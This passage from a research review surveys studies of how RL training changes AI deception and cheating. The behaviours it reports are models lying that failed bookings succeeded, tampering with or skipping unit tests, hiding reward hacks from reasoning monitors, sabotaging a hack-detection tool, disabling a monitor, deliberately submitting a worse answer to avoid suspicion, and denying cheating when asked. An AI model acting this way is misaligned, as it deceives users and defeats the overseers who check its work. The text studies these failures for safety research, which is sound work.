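Nobody asked the models to mislead anyone, and the result doesn't depend on whether they intended to. RLHF reinforces answers that evaluators approve of. If evaluators catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, the subtle errors earn more reward and make up a larger share of the errors that remain. The result is strong evidence of persuasive wrong answers, but it doesn't show how many of them contradicted the model's own beliefs. Wen and colleagues also tried a probing method that can detect deliberately planted deception from a model's internal activity, but it did not generalize to the deception that arose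 in RLHF.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant over repeated rounds on conversation ratings from language models playing the users. In one setting, the assistant was supposed to make bookings but sometimes ran into a system error. It learned to tell users after these errors that the booking had succeeded, since users who believed this gave better ratings. The claim contradicts the record of what the assistant did, so it is a lie in the narrower sense as well as a false statement.

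The researchers then made only 2% of the users vulnerable to manipulation. The assistant learned to identify and manipulate these users while behaving properly with everyone else. An average over all users would nearly hide this. If an assistant deceives 90% of the vulnerable users and nobody else, its overall rate is only 1.8%, and a sample of 100 conversations has about a one in six chance of containing no deception. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs separate rates for different kinds of user.

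Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, adding safety training and using a language model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. Both helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others, which is what we would expect from selection if a filter catches only the obvious cases.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured indifference to truth in *Machine Bullshit*, taking the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that disregards whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

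1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between a model's belief that something is true, expressed as a probability, and whether it claims that it is true. The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a shopping assistant is certain that 50 products have a feature and that 50 others lack it. It claims the feature for all of the first group and for 40 of the second. The correlation is 0.33 and the index is 0.67. An assistant that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would score 0, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. The index can't distinguish a consistent liar from an honest model, so researchers have to report the rate of false claims alongside it.

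In simulated shopping conversations, RLHF nearly doubled the index from its starting value of 0.38. When a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the share of responses claiming or implying that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, an enrichment ratio of 5.8. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Customer satisfaction also rose. Liang and colleagues interpret the change in responses as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth, since the models' beliefs still indicated reasonably well which products had the feature.

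All three studies used a reward that depended on someone's impression of an answer. A related problem soon appeared in a real product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update and explained that its training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By then, developers were also doing more RL with automatic checks, such as test suites, which don't depend on anyone's impression. More recent studies have therefore tested whether RL on tasks such as coding also affects deception.

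### When the reward is passing a test

The clearest comparison comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which tested two copies of a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family. Both had learned to program through RL on the same distribution of tasks, but with different graders. One grader did not detect when the model modified the unit tests, and the copy trained with it was cheating about 80% of the time by the end of training. The copy trained with a stricter grader almost never attempted to cheat.

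The researchers then measured "tool deception" by asking questions that require a tool the model doesn't have. They counted the model as deceptive if it confidently answered anyway. Like the invented website visit in the museum example, this gives users a false impression of how the model got its answer. Wang and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the behavior in a pre-release version of o3 and suggested that reward hacking and RL based only on outcomes partly caused it.

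During training, tool deception rose in the copy trained with the weak grader and fell in the copy trained with the strict one. Because the starting model and the tasks were the same, the difference between the graders is the most likely cause. The strict-grader run shows that RL on programming tasks doesn't have to increase this kind of deception, even when the reward depends on whether the code works. But only one model was trained with each grader, so the comparison doesn't show how much the curves would vary between training runs.

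Wang and colleagues also asked the cheating and honest copies of o3-mini about events after the model's training data ended. The model can't know the answers, so these questions measure how often it makes them up. The cheating copy did not make up more answers than the honest copy, so its tool deception doesn't seem to have come from a general increase in making things up.

A standard misalignment test did not detect the change. Both copies scored 0% on its 44 prompts, which were designed to bring out malicious or illegal suggestions, for example by asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. Cheating had made the model more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not openly malicious.

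After supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 programming answers that modified, skipped or hardcoded tests, GPT-4o also scored higher than a non-cheating control on tool deception, sabotage and invented facts. Training on cheating can therefore lead to other misbehavior without RL. A model could also pick up this misbehavior by training on the outputs of another model that learned to cheat, much as the goblin habit got into GPT-5.5's SFT data.

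The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that is active in text where one character lies to another. Strengthening this feature made GPT-4o more prone to tool deception. A different feature, which they call the "toxic persona", drives the open misalignment that appears after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made GPT-4o more prone to sabotage and to inventing facts, but not to tool deception. This suggests that at least two internal changes can make a model less trustworthy, and a test built to detect one may miss the other.

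In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these domains made the models misaligned on unrelated prompts, and they sometimes described themselves in their reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. False advice increased here because the graders rewarded it, whereas neither grader in the programming runs scored honesty about tools.

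*Capability-Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk* (2026) used four "vulnerability games", RL environments that each contain a loophole. Models learned to exploit the loopholes at the expense of doing the task correctly or safely, and some of these strategies carried over to new tasks. The games provide indirect evidence about deception, because a model can exploit a loophole without lying. They suggest that what a model learns from a flawed grader can spread, and the o3-mini comparison measures whether it spreads to misleading answers.

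### Lying after ordinary bug-fixing

Lying may increase even without a flawed grader. Khursheed and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that included a rule to be honest. The "assigned rules" constitution presented its rules as binding because it assigned them, while the "value-grounded" one justified them by their benefit to the United States. The researchers then trained both models further with RL in coding environments that rewarded cheating. As a control, they trained separate copies with RL on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, restoring the test files before grading so that editing them earned no reward.

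The models' rates of lying on MASK were:

| | Before coding RL | After bug-fixing RL | After RL that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Value-grounded | 18.2% | 22.7% | 20.0% |

RL on ordinary bug-fixing, the control, gave enrichment ratios of 1.35 and 1.25. The value-grounded model lied more after this training than after RL that rewarded cheating. In the assigned-rules model, lying rose from 18.6% to 29.4% after RL that rewarded cheating. Bug-fixing RL alone produced a rise more than half as large, so without the control, the whole increase could have been attributed to learning to cheat.

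Test tampering can't easily explain why lying rose after bug-fixing RL. On a benchmark of contradictory software tasks, both models cheated less after this training than before it. If a single tendency towards dishonesty drove both lying and cheating, cheating on these tasks should have risen too.

Another possible explanation is that further RL undid some of the character training. The models' trained preference for American companies weakened after bug-fixing RL, which is some evidence for this. But undoing the character training should move a model back towards the original gpt-oss-20b, and the models' lying had already returned close to the original rate before bug-fixing RL began, then rose further. The result also doesn't show whether the original gpt-oss-20b would lie more after bug-fixing RL, since only the character-trained models received it.

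These changes are small enough to require caution. Khursheed and colleagues ran the bug-fixing training once per model, and the figures for RL that rewarded cheating are averages of only two usable runs for the assigned-rules model and three for the value-grounded one. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. On a test of 500 questions, for example, a rise from 18.2% to 22.7% would have an unpaired 95% interval of about −0.5 to 9.5 points, which includes zero. Both rates rose, but it would take more training runs to establish that bug-fixing RL makes models lie more.

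Earlier training stages also complicate the choice of which model to treat as "before". Lying on MASK fell when the models learned the constitution from synthetic documents and SFT. It rose again during RL, when a language model graded their answers to questions about the constitution by how well they followed it, including its honesty rule.

Rewarding the original gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics made it lie more on MASK, but the same training barely raised the character-trained models' lying rates. Character training thus seems to have limited the spread of dishonesty from this reward, but not to have prevented an increase after coding RL. These experiments change the reward, whereas *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader and examines promise-breaking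 among other behaviors.

### Using RL to reduce deception

Jagadeesh and colleagues used RL to make models more honest. Their training conversations cover 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. A language model wrote each conversation so that the good answer required judgment. In one, a user can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks about it. The criteria reward retracting the claim and penalize inventing another citation.

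These conversations made up 5% of the trait-trained model's RL data. The model did better than the standard-RL control on MASK and DeceptionBench, which both test for dishonesty. It also did better on a test of deceptive tool use, although the added conversations didn't train honesty during tool use. Across all 53 tests, which also covered areas such as reward hacking and health, scores improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were significant.

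Jagadeesh and colleagues used a second model to test how far honesty training carries over. Its added 5% was all health conversations, but it also became less deceptive in other domains. On a test for deception visible in a model's reasoning, where higher scores mean less deception, it scored 0.663 and the control scored 0.595. If the score is the share of responses without deception, the deceptive share was 33.7% instead of 40.5%, a ratio of 0.83. The researchers say in their summary that this transfer initially surprised them.

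Because the control also had RL, the trait-trained model could lie less than the control but still more than the model it came from. For example, standard RL might raise lying from 20% to 26%, and trait training might raise it only to 22%. This matters because training on ordinary bug-fixing appears to have raised lying in gpt-oss-20b.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness and instruction-following in place of the trait reward. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, one of which measured deception about images. The model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven of them. The gains therefore depended on what the grader rewarded, not just on the conversations.

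Refusals explain part of the change but not all of it. A model that declines to answer can't give a deceptive answer, and the trait-trained model refused more often than the control on the alignment tests (23.9% compared with 13.2%). On the test of deceptive tool use, its refusal rate was 16.1 points higher. When the researchers compared only the prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still scored 0.072 higher on avoiding deceptive tool use. It also refused more often in everyday conversations (2.7% compared with 1.5%), so users would get somewhat more refusals along with the additional honesty.

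The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave better on them. That is less likely to be the whole explanation because 16 of the 53 evaluations drew on real use of OpenAI's products, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. However, the average gain on these 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. The smaller gain could mean that some of the improvement appears only on artificial tests, or that these evaluations measure behaviors with less room to improve.

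Trait training also made the model more resistant to prompts asking for misleading advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues prompted both the trait-trained model and a control model to give inaccurate or misleading medical guidance. Across five health and mental-health tests, the control's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so trait training had not made the model less responsive to that helpful instruction.

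Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce OpenAI's main results with open models. OpenAI had not released its data or training environments, so they made their own conversations and combined them with public tasks with automatic checks. They trained gpt-oss-20b for 100 GRPO steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses to each. As in OpenAI's study, the model improved on the trained traits in new domains and on separate alignment tests, and became more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona.

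The effects were much weaker in the other models Samyani and Jozdien tested, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small, so both clear successes so far have come from OpenAI models. The researchers suggest that their synthetic conversations may not have been good enough to improve the other models, and that newer models may have had less room for improvement.

Reporting ratios as well as differences would help test the second explanation, that the second model improved less because it had less deception to remove. If training lowers one model's deception rate from 30% to 20% and another's from 3% to 2%, the first improves by ten points and the second by only one, but both rates fall by a third. Similar ratios would suggest that the training works equally well on both models and would support this explanation. If the second model's ratio stayed near 1, the explanation would be a poor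 one, and better training conversations would be the next thing to try.

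## Test tampering before and after training on automatic checks

The o3-mini copy that became more deceptive during RL had also learned to modify its unit tests. Training on automatic checks rewards anything that makes the checks pass, and a coding agent can often edit the tests as easily as the program. Before-and-after studies of tampering are difficult because many models almost never tamper at first, a problem that studies of sycophancy rarely have. Researchers have therefore taught some models to tamper before RL begins.

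### What counts as tampering

A model tampers with a test when it changes the test, or whatever runs the test and records the result, so that an unsolved task passes. Several other actions look like tampering in a log.

| What the model does | Label | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites a test so that it accepts any answer | Tampering | The solution fails the original test |
| Interferes with the program that runs the tests | Tampering | The solution fails when the tests run normally |
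| Writes code that handles only the known test cases | Special-casing | The tests are intact, but new cases fail |
| Turns off the tests it can't pass | Tampering if it presents the task as finished | What the model tells the user |
| Corrects a test that contradicts the task | Legitimate repair | Wrong solutions still fail the corrected test |
| Copies the answer from a file outside the task | Leakage | The record of which files the model read |

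Repairs to faulty tests are the hardest edits to label. Suppose a task asks for a function that rounds halves up, but a test expects 2.5 to become 2. A correct program fails this test, and changing the expected value to 3 corrects the test. Deleting the test also lets the correct program pass, but it lets wrong programs pass too. Labelers can tell these edits apart by running a deliberately wrong program against the edited tests. If the user told the model not to change the tests, even the good repair violates an instruction, and a study should count that violation separately.

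How a study defines the behavior can greatly change the enrichment ratio. In the running example, tampering rises from 4 to 60 cases in 2,000 responses, a ratio of 15. If special-casing rises from 40 to 50 over the same training and a study counts both as "cheating", the total rises from 44 to 110, a ratio of 2.5.

Running each solution against an untouched copy of the tests reveals most tampering. Detecting special-casing requires extra hidden tests, which also catch honest mistakes. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared a flawed check with a secure one in this way and found that many apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that the flawed check had missed. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting automatically detectable hacks in the tasks, but it counts only those hacks.

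*Reward Hacking Benchmark* detects exploits with fixed rules that search each run's commands, file reads and edits. In an audit, human reviewers agreed with 47 of 50 flagged runs and found no missed exploits in 50 unflagged ones. However, finding none in 50 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%, nearly as high as the benchmark's average exploit rate of 6.5%.

### Early evidence from 2024 and 2025

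In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a sequence of tasks with flawed rewards. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then tested the model on a task it had not trained on, where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited the code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (about 0.14%). A baseline model without this training never did so in 100,000 attempts.

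Zero cases in 100,000 rule out rates above about 0.003% with 95% confidence, so the behavior became at least 45 times as common. Training had never rewarded this particular act, so the increase must have carried over from the earlier tasks. But the tasks were artificial, and even after the full sequence the model tampered with its reward less than 0.2% of the time.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes reward hacking during the training of a frontier reasoning model. Two hacks worked across the coding environments and became widespread. One ended the program before the tests could fail, and the other skipped the tests. A language model that read the agent's reasoning caught these hacks far more often than one that saw only its actions. When the researchers penalized reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the agent learned to cheat without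 mentioning it in its reasoning.

A monitor used in training can therefore become unreliable for measuring the result. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that monitors which work well early in training may miss the hacks that develop later. Suppose tampering rises from 10% to 20% during RL, while the share that the monitor catches falls from 90% to 20%. The measured rate then drops from 9% to 4%, even though tampering has doubled.

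### From tampering to sabotage

The most influential before-and-after study is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, continued pretraining a model on data that included synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. After a short warm start on coding transcripts, they ran RL in environments from Anthropic's real training that were vulnerable to those cheats.

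The model hacked in under 1% of attempts at the start of RL. Because hacks earned full reward, they became more common until the model usually passed by cheating. Other misbehavior increased at about the same point in training, although nothing in the RL rewarded it. When researchers asked the model to work on code for a tool that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned about how to hide them in about half of its responses.

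The documents alone had not raised the model's misalignment scores, so the increase came during RL. Ordinary chat-based safety training afterwards made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

In one variation, the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost all the time, but wider misalignment was 75–90% lower. This is probably because cheating against the developer's wishes teaches a model something about its own character, while cheating with permission mainly teaches it how to cheat. Two training runs can therefore enrich tampering equally but differ greatly in what else they enrich.

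### Is the starting rate artificial?

Teaching a model about hacks before RL affects how often it hacks at the start, and therefore the ratio. MacDiarmid and colleagues did it because RL can reinforce a hack only if the model tries it. In 8,000 attempts, a model that hacks 0.5% of the time will produce about 40 hacks, while one that hacks 0.005% of the time will probably produce none, and the run may end before hacking can become more frequent.

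The second reason is realism, since ordinary pretraining text increasingly describes these hacks anyway. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) agree in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that such documents could easily end up in a pretraining corpus and may already have.

The figure of under 1% is the right baseline for measuring the effect of RL, because the models before and after RL had both read the documents. It is an artificial estimate of how often an untouched model would hack. The experiment also can't show how likely RL would have been to find the hacks without help.

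Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the procedure on open models and tested them after training on the documents but before RL. The models had learned how the hacks worked, but most were no more likely to use them unless the prompt mildly encouraged it.

Training on the documents significantly raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 3 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any RL. A study that compared the finished Olmo model with the original base model would have wrongly attributed part of this increase to RL.

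### Results from open models

Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo 3 models and two gpt-oss models on competition programming problems that were vulnerable to three hacks. In one setting, the models learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 synthetic documents. In the other, the prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them. For comparison, the researchers ran the same RL with the hacks disabled.

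With the hacks in the prompt, all four models learned to use them under most settings of the KL penalty, despite the instruction. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither gpt-oss model did. One Olmo 32B run learned to hack and later stopped, so a comparison using only its last checkpoint would not have shown the hacking.

Wider misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's study. The Olmo runs that had learned from documents averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across six tests. Most of this came from one test, which measured whether the model would frame a colleague. The worst run did so 65% of the time but scored no more than 5.5% on any other test. Its second seed framed the colleague 39% of the time.

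Olmo 7B drifted slightly towards misalignment even in control runs where RL offered no hacks, which makes its increase in misalignment harder to attribute to hacking. For Olmo 32B, the increase over the control was significant. With an accidental combination of documents and prompt, gpt-oss-120b learned to hack and became significantly *less* misaligned.

Olmo 32B more often hacked without saying so in its reasoning when the KL penalty was higher. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 28% of exploits by models with visible reasoning came with no explicit rationale. A study that counts hacks by searching the reasoning for an intention to cheat will miss cases like these, and may miss more after one kind of training than another.

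In one set of RL runs without any documents or hints, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b trained on a varied collection of hackable coding tasks and found the hacks themselves. Afterwards they also hacked more often on tasks they had not seen, mainly those similar to the training tasks. Both models scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's study before and after RL, except that Kimi sometimes disabled a monitor, which it had already done before training.

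Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code did make the two models broadly misaligned, but strongly worded training prompts that called hacking unacceptable did not. Both models kept hacking, and their reasoning never mentioned the prompt.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trouble getting models to hack. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on them. It measured hacking as the gap between the flawed check's score and a secure check's score. During training, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Hacking became common only when the prompt asked the models to look for exploits.

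The group then switched to supervised fine-tuning on 13 kinds of exploit and tested the models on 13 others. Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b each found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, gpt-oss-20b used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to hack, but gpt-oss-20b did it more readily, which fits the large rise in cheating that Khursheed and colleagues produced in that model with RL.

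### Why the results differ

| Model | How it could learn of the hacks | Hacking after RL | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Documents | Nearly constant | Clear rise |
| Olmo 3 | Documents | Common | Uneven rise |
| gpt-oss | Documents | Not learned | Not attributable to hacking |
| Olmo 3 and gpt-oss | Prompt | Common under most settings | Small, uneven rise |
| Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b | Trial and error | Common | Almost none |
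| Qwen 3 | Clues in the problem descriptions | Very slow growth | Not the subject of the study |

The choice of model alone can't explain whether hacking appears, because the table shows both outcomes for gpt-oss-120b. The model failed to learn three specific hacks from documents but discovered many others in more varied environments. A plausible reason is that varied tasks offer more ways to cheat, and the model has to find only one of them by chance for RL to reinforce it.

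It is harder to explain why wider misalignment follows in some cases and not others. The Claude and Olmo models that learned from documents were close to their base models when RL began, whereas Kimi and gpt-oss had already had their developers' full post-training. That earlier training may have taught them to treat a hack as a coding trick with no bearing on how they should behave elsewhere. The documents might also matter because they present "reward hacking" as a single trait of a bad AI, while models trained by trial and error may pick up a collection of separate tricks.

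These explanations are difficult to separate because the studies changed the model, the documents and the environments together. The Olmo 3 family is the best one for testing them. Researchers could run the same RL from an early and a late checkpoint, with and without the documents, using several seeds for each combination. Until someone does this, Anthropic's result is good evidence that tampering can spread into sabotage, but it doesn't reliably show how often this will happen.

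### What a comparison of siblings isolates

Comparing finished models that share a base model takes less compute. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* does this with DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had overall exploit rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. The 13.3-point difference has a 95% interval of 8.9 to 17.4 points, but the ratio is much less certain. The benchmark scored 240 steps and 35 longer chains for each model, so the rates correspond to about 2 cases for V3 and about 38 for R1-Zero. A ratio based on those counts has an interval of roughly 5 to 80.

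R1-Zero and V3 share their architecture and pretraining, so the gap must come from post-training. But the comparison can't show whether R1-Zero's RL raised the rate or V3's fine-tuning lowered it. The gap would come entirely from V3's post-training if their common base model exploited 14% of the tasks, and entirely from R1-Zero's RL if it exploited 0.6%. V3's post-training also included some RL, so this isn't a comparison of a model with RL to one without.

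Measuring test tampering in the base model would in principle show whether training increased it, but a base model may struggle to use the tools at all, and would then have little opportunity to cheat.

V3's exploits were mostly leakage, while R1-Zero more often skipped required steps or tampered. The ratio for tampering alone could therefore be well above the overall ratio, but 2 cases from V3 are too few to estimate it.

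The difference runs in the same direction for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For example, GPT-4o is at 0.9% and o3 at 11.8%. This evidence is weaker because the models differ in more ways and the result depends on which models the paper treats as mainly RL-trained. The paper counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.9%) as mainly RL-trained but not the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0%), although both are reasoning models.

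Harder versions of the tasks raised the exploit rate of all 13 models, as the formula for hard prompts would predict. V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The difference between them widened from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, while the ratio of R1-Zero's rate to V3's fell from about 23 to about 6.

Restricting file access and protecting the benchmark's checks cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, a larger effect than most differences between models. The models still completed almost as many tasks (82.8%, compared with 83.2% before).

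### How often the newest models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the same test.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
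|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in this table mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be sampling error. All of these developers train with RL on a large scale, so the gap also shows that such training doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often.

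Gray Swan's cheating rates cover more than test tampering. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using, which counted as cheating although there was no test to tamper with. The rates also have no pre-RL baseline, so they can't show whether RL raised or lowered them.

Other tests of recent models give quite different figures. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results for five models on cybersecurity tasks, where cheating meant breaking the rules or going outside the task. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating attempts in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked.

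A task's wording and context can change the rate of cheating more than the choice of model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Asking for honesty doesn't reliably reduce cheating. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, cited in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for methods the task's designer would have intended.

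A low score may also depend on the model recognizing the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%).

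These experiments took a couple of days, and peralice calls them tentative. On the wider benchmark they came from, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The graders flagged some runs in which Fable's account of its solution sounded honest. At first peralice thought these were grading errors, but the code showed that Fable had misreported the numbers it used.

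## Telling reward-seeking from other causes of the same behavior

Suppose a coding model leaves its tests alone in 98% of attempts, both before and after RL. The enrichment ratio for tampering is 1, even if RL changed the reason the model leaves the tests alone. It might have been solving the task as asked before RL, and might now expect hidden checks to catch any edit. In that case, if both versions work where there appear to be no checks, the RL version may start to tamper while the earlier version still leaves the tests alone.

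Schoen and Nitishinskaya found something similar in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), which followed the company's o3 model through RL meant to raise its capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model answers a survey privately and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The rate of misaligned actions was high throughout and showed no significant net change, while the model reasoned increasingly about who might be checking its answers and what the test rewarded.

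### Reward-seeking, reward hacking and metagaming

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Grader" here also covers the scoring of an evaluation and a monitor that watches a deployed model. Reward hacking means getting reward by an unintended route, whatever the model believes about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario.

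Reward hacking, reward-seeking and metagaming can each occur without the other two. A model that skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking, but it isn't considering the grader. If a prompt mentions an automatic checker and the model solves the task honestly only because the checker would catch a shortcut, the model is reward-seeking. It hasn't hacked anything, and it isn't metagaming because the checker is part of the task. If a model remarks that a task looks like an evaluation, but its reasons for doing what the user asked are unrelated to that, it is only metagaming.

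Reward-seeking and other causes can also occur together. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's safety report on the release, describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, argues that distinguishing reward-seeking from other causes matters for predicting what a model will do in new situations. Meinke's example is that AI models hacked into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of reward. But a strong drive to finish the task could lead to the same act, so the behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is right. A contributor to the discussion in *2025 era reward hacking does not show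 that reward is the optimization target* takes roughly the second view of o3, suggesting that it wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts and would not short-circuit its own reward if it could.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reading a model's reasoning misses some reward-seeking. On evaluations designed to elicit it, Højmark and colleagues found that an early and a late o3 checkpoint reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about the grader. Both rates were almost the same at the two checkpoints, so neither would have shown much change during RL.

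Researchers could instead describe the grader in the prompt. In one such test, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The late o3 checkpoint returned 4. However, a model that recognizes the block as a trap may return an odd number because it thinks the real grader wants one. It would then look obedient to the user while still trying to please a grader. GPT-5.5 treated a similar conflict as a test and sided with the user. Prompts can also strongly affect the behavior they are meant to measure, as when peralice found that one line about a benchmark sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating.

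Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs through training. Their method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, works as follows:

1. Choose two options with no right answer, such as building a list in Python with a one-line "comprehension" or with a for-loop.
2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. Have it write as many in which another authority, such as users, prefers for-loops.
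3. Train one copy of the checkpoint to predict the text of both sets, about 20 million tokens in total.
4. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
5. Give both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning these preferences, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. Three invented models illustrate how it works:

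| Model | Copy 1: grader rewards comprehensions, users prefer loops | Copy 2: grader rewards loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 80% | 20% | +60 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 80% | −60 points |
| Follows neither | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Averaged over both copies, all three models use comprehensions half the time, so only the difference between the copies shows whose preference each model follows. A difference of zero is ambiguous, because a model that gives equal weight to the grader and to users would also produce it.

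The opposing authority is necessary because a model taught only that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users want them too, and write them to serve users. Højmark and colleagues call this "belief transfer" and saw it in their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European Union law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and began using comprehensions. When they taught one belief at a time, the measured shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described, so it didn't show which authority the model was trying to please.

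Training on thousands of documents about comprehensions could make a model write more comprehensions, regardless of who prefers them. Comparing the two copies should largely cancel this effect, because both train on documents about both options.

The documents describe what the authorities prefer but not how AI models respond. An earlier experiment by Anthropic used two opposed sets of documents, one of which described a fictional Claude driven to maximize reward and prone to reward hacking. A model trained on such text might just imitate the character, and its behavior would then reveal little about how it responds to a grader.

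### Checks on models with a known disposition

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues first fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 percentage points.

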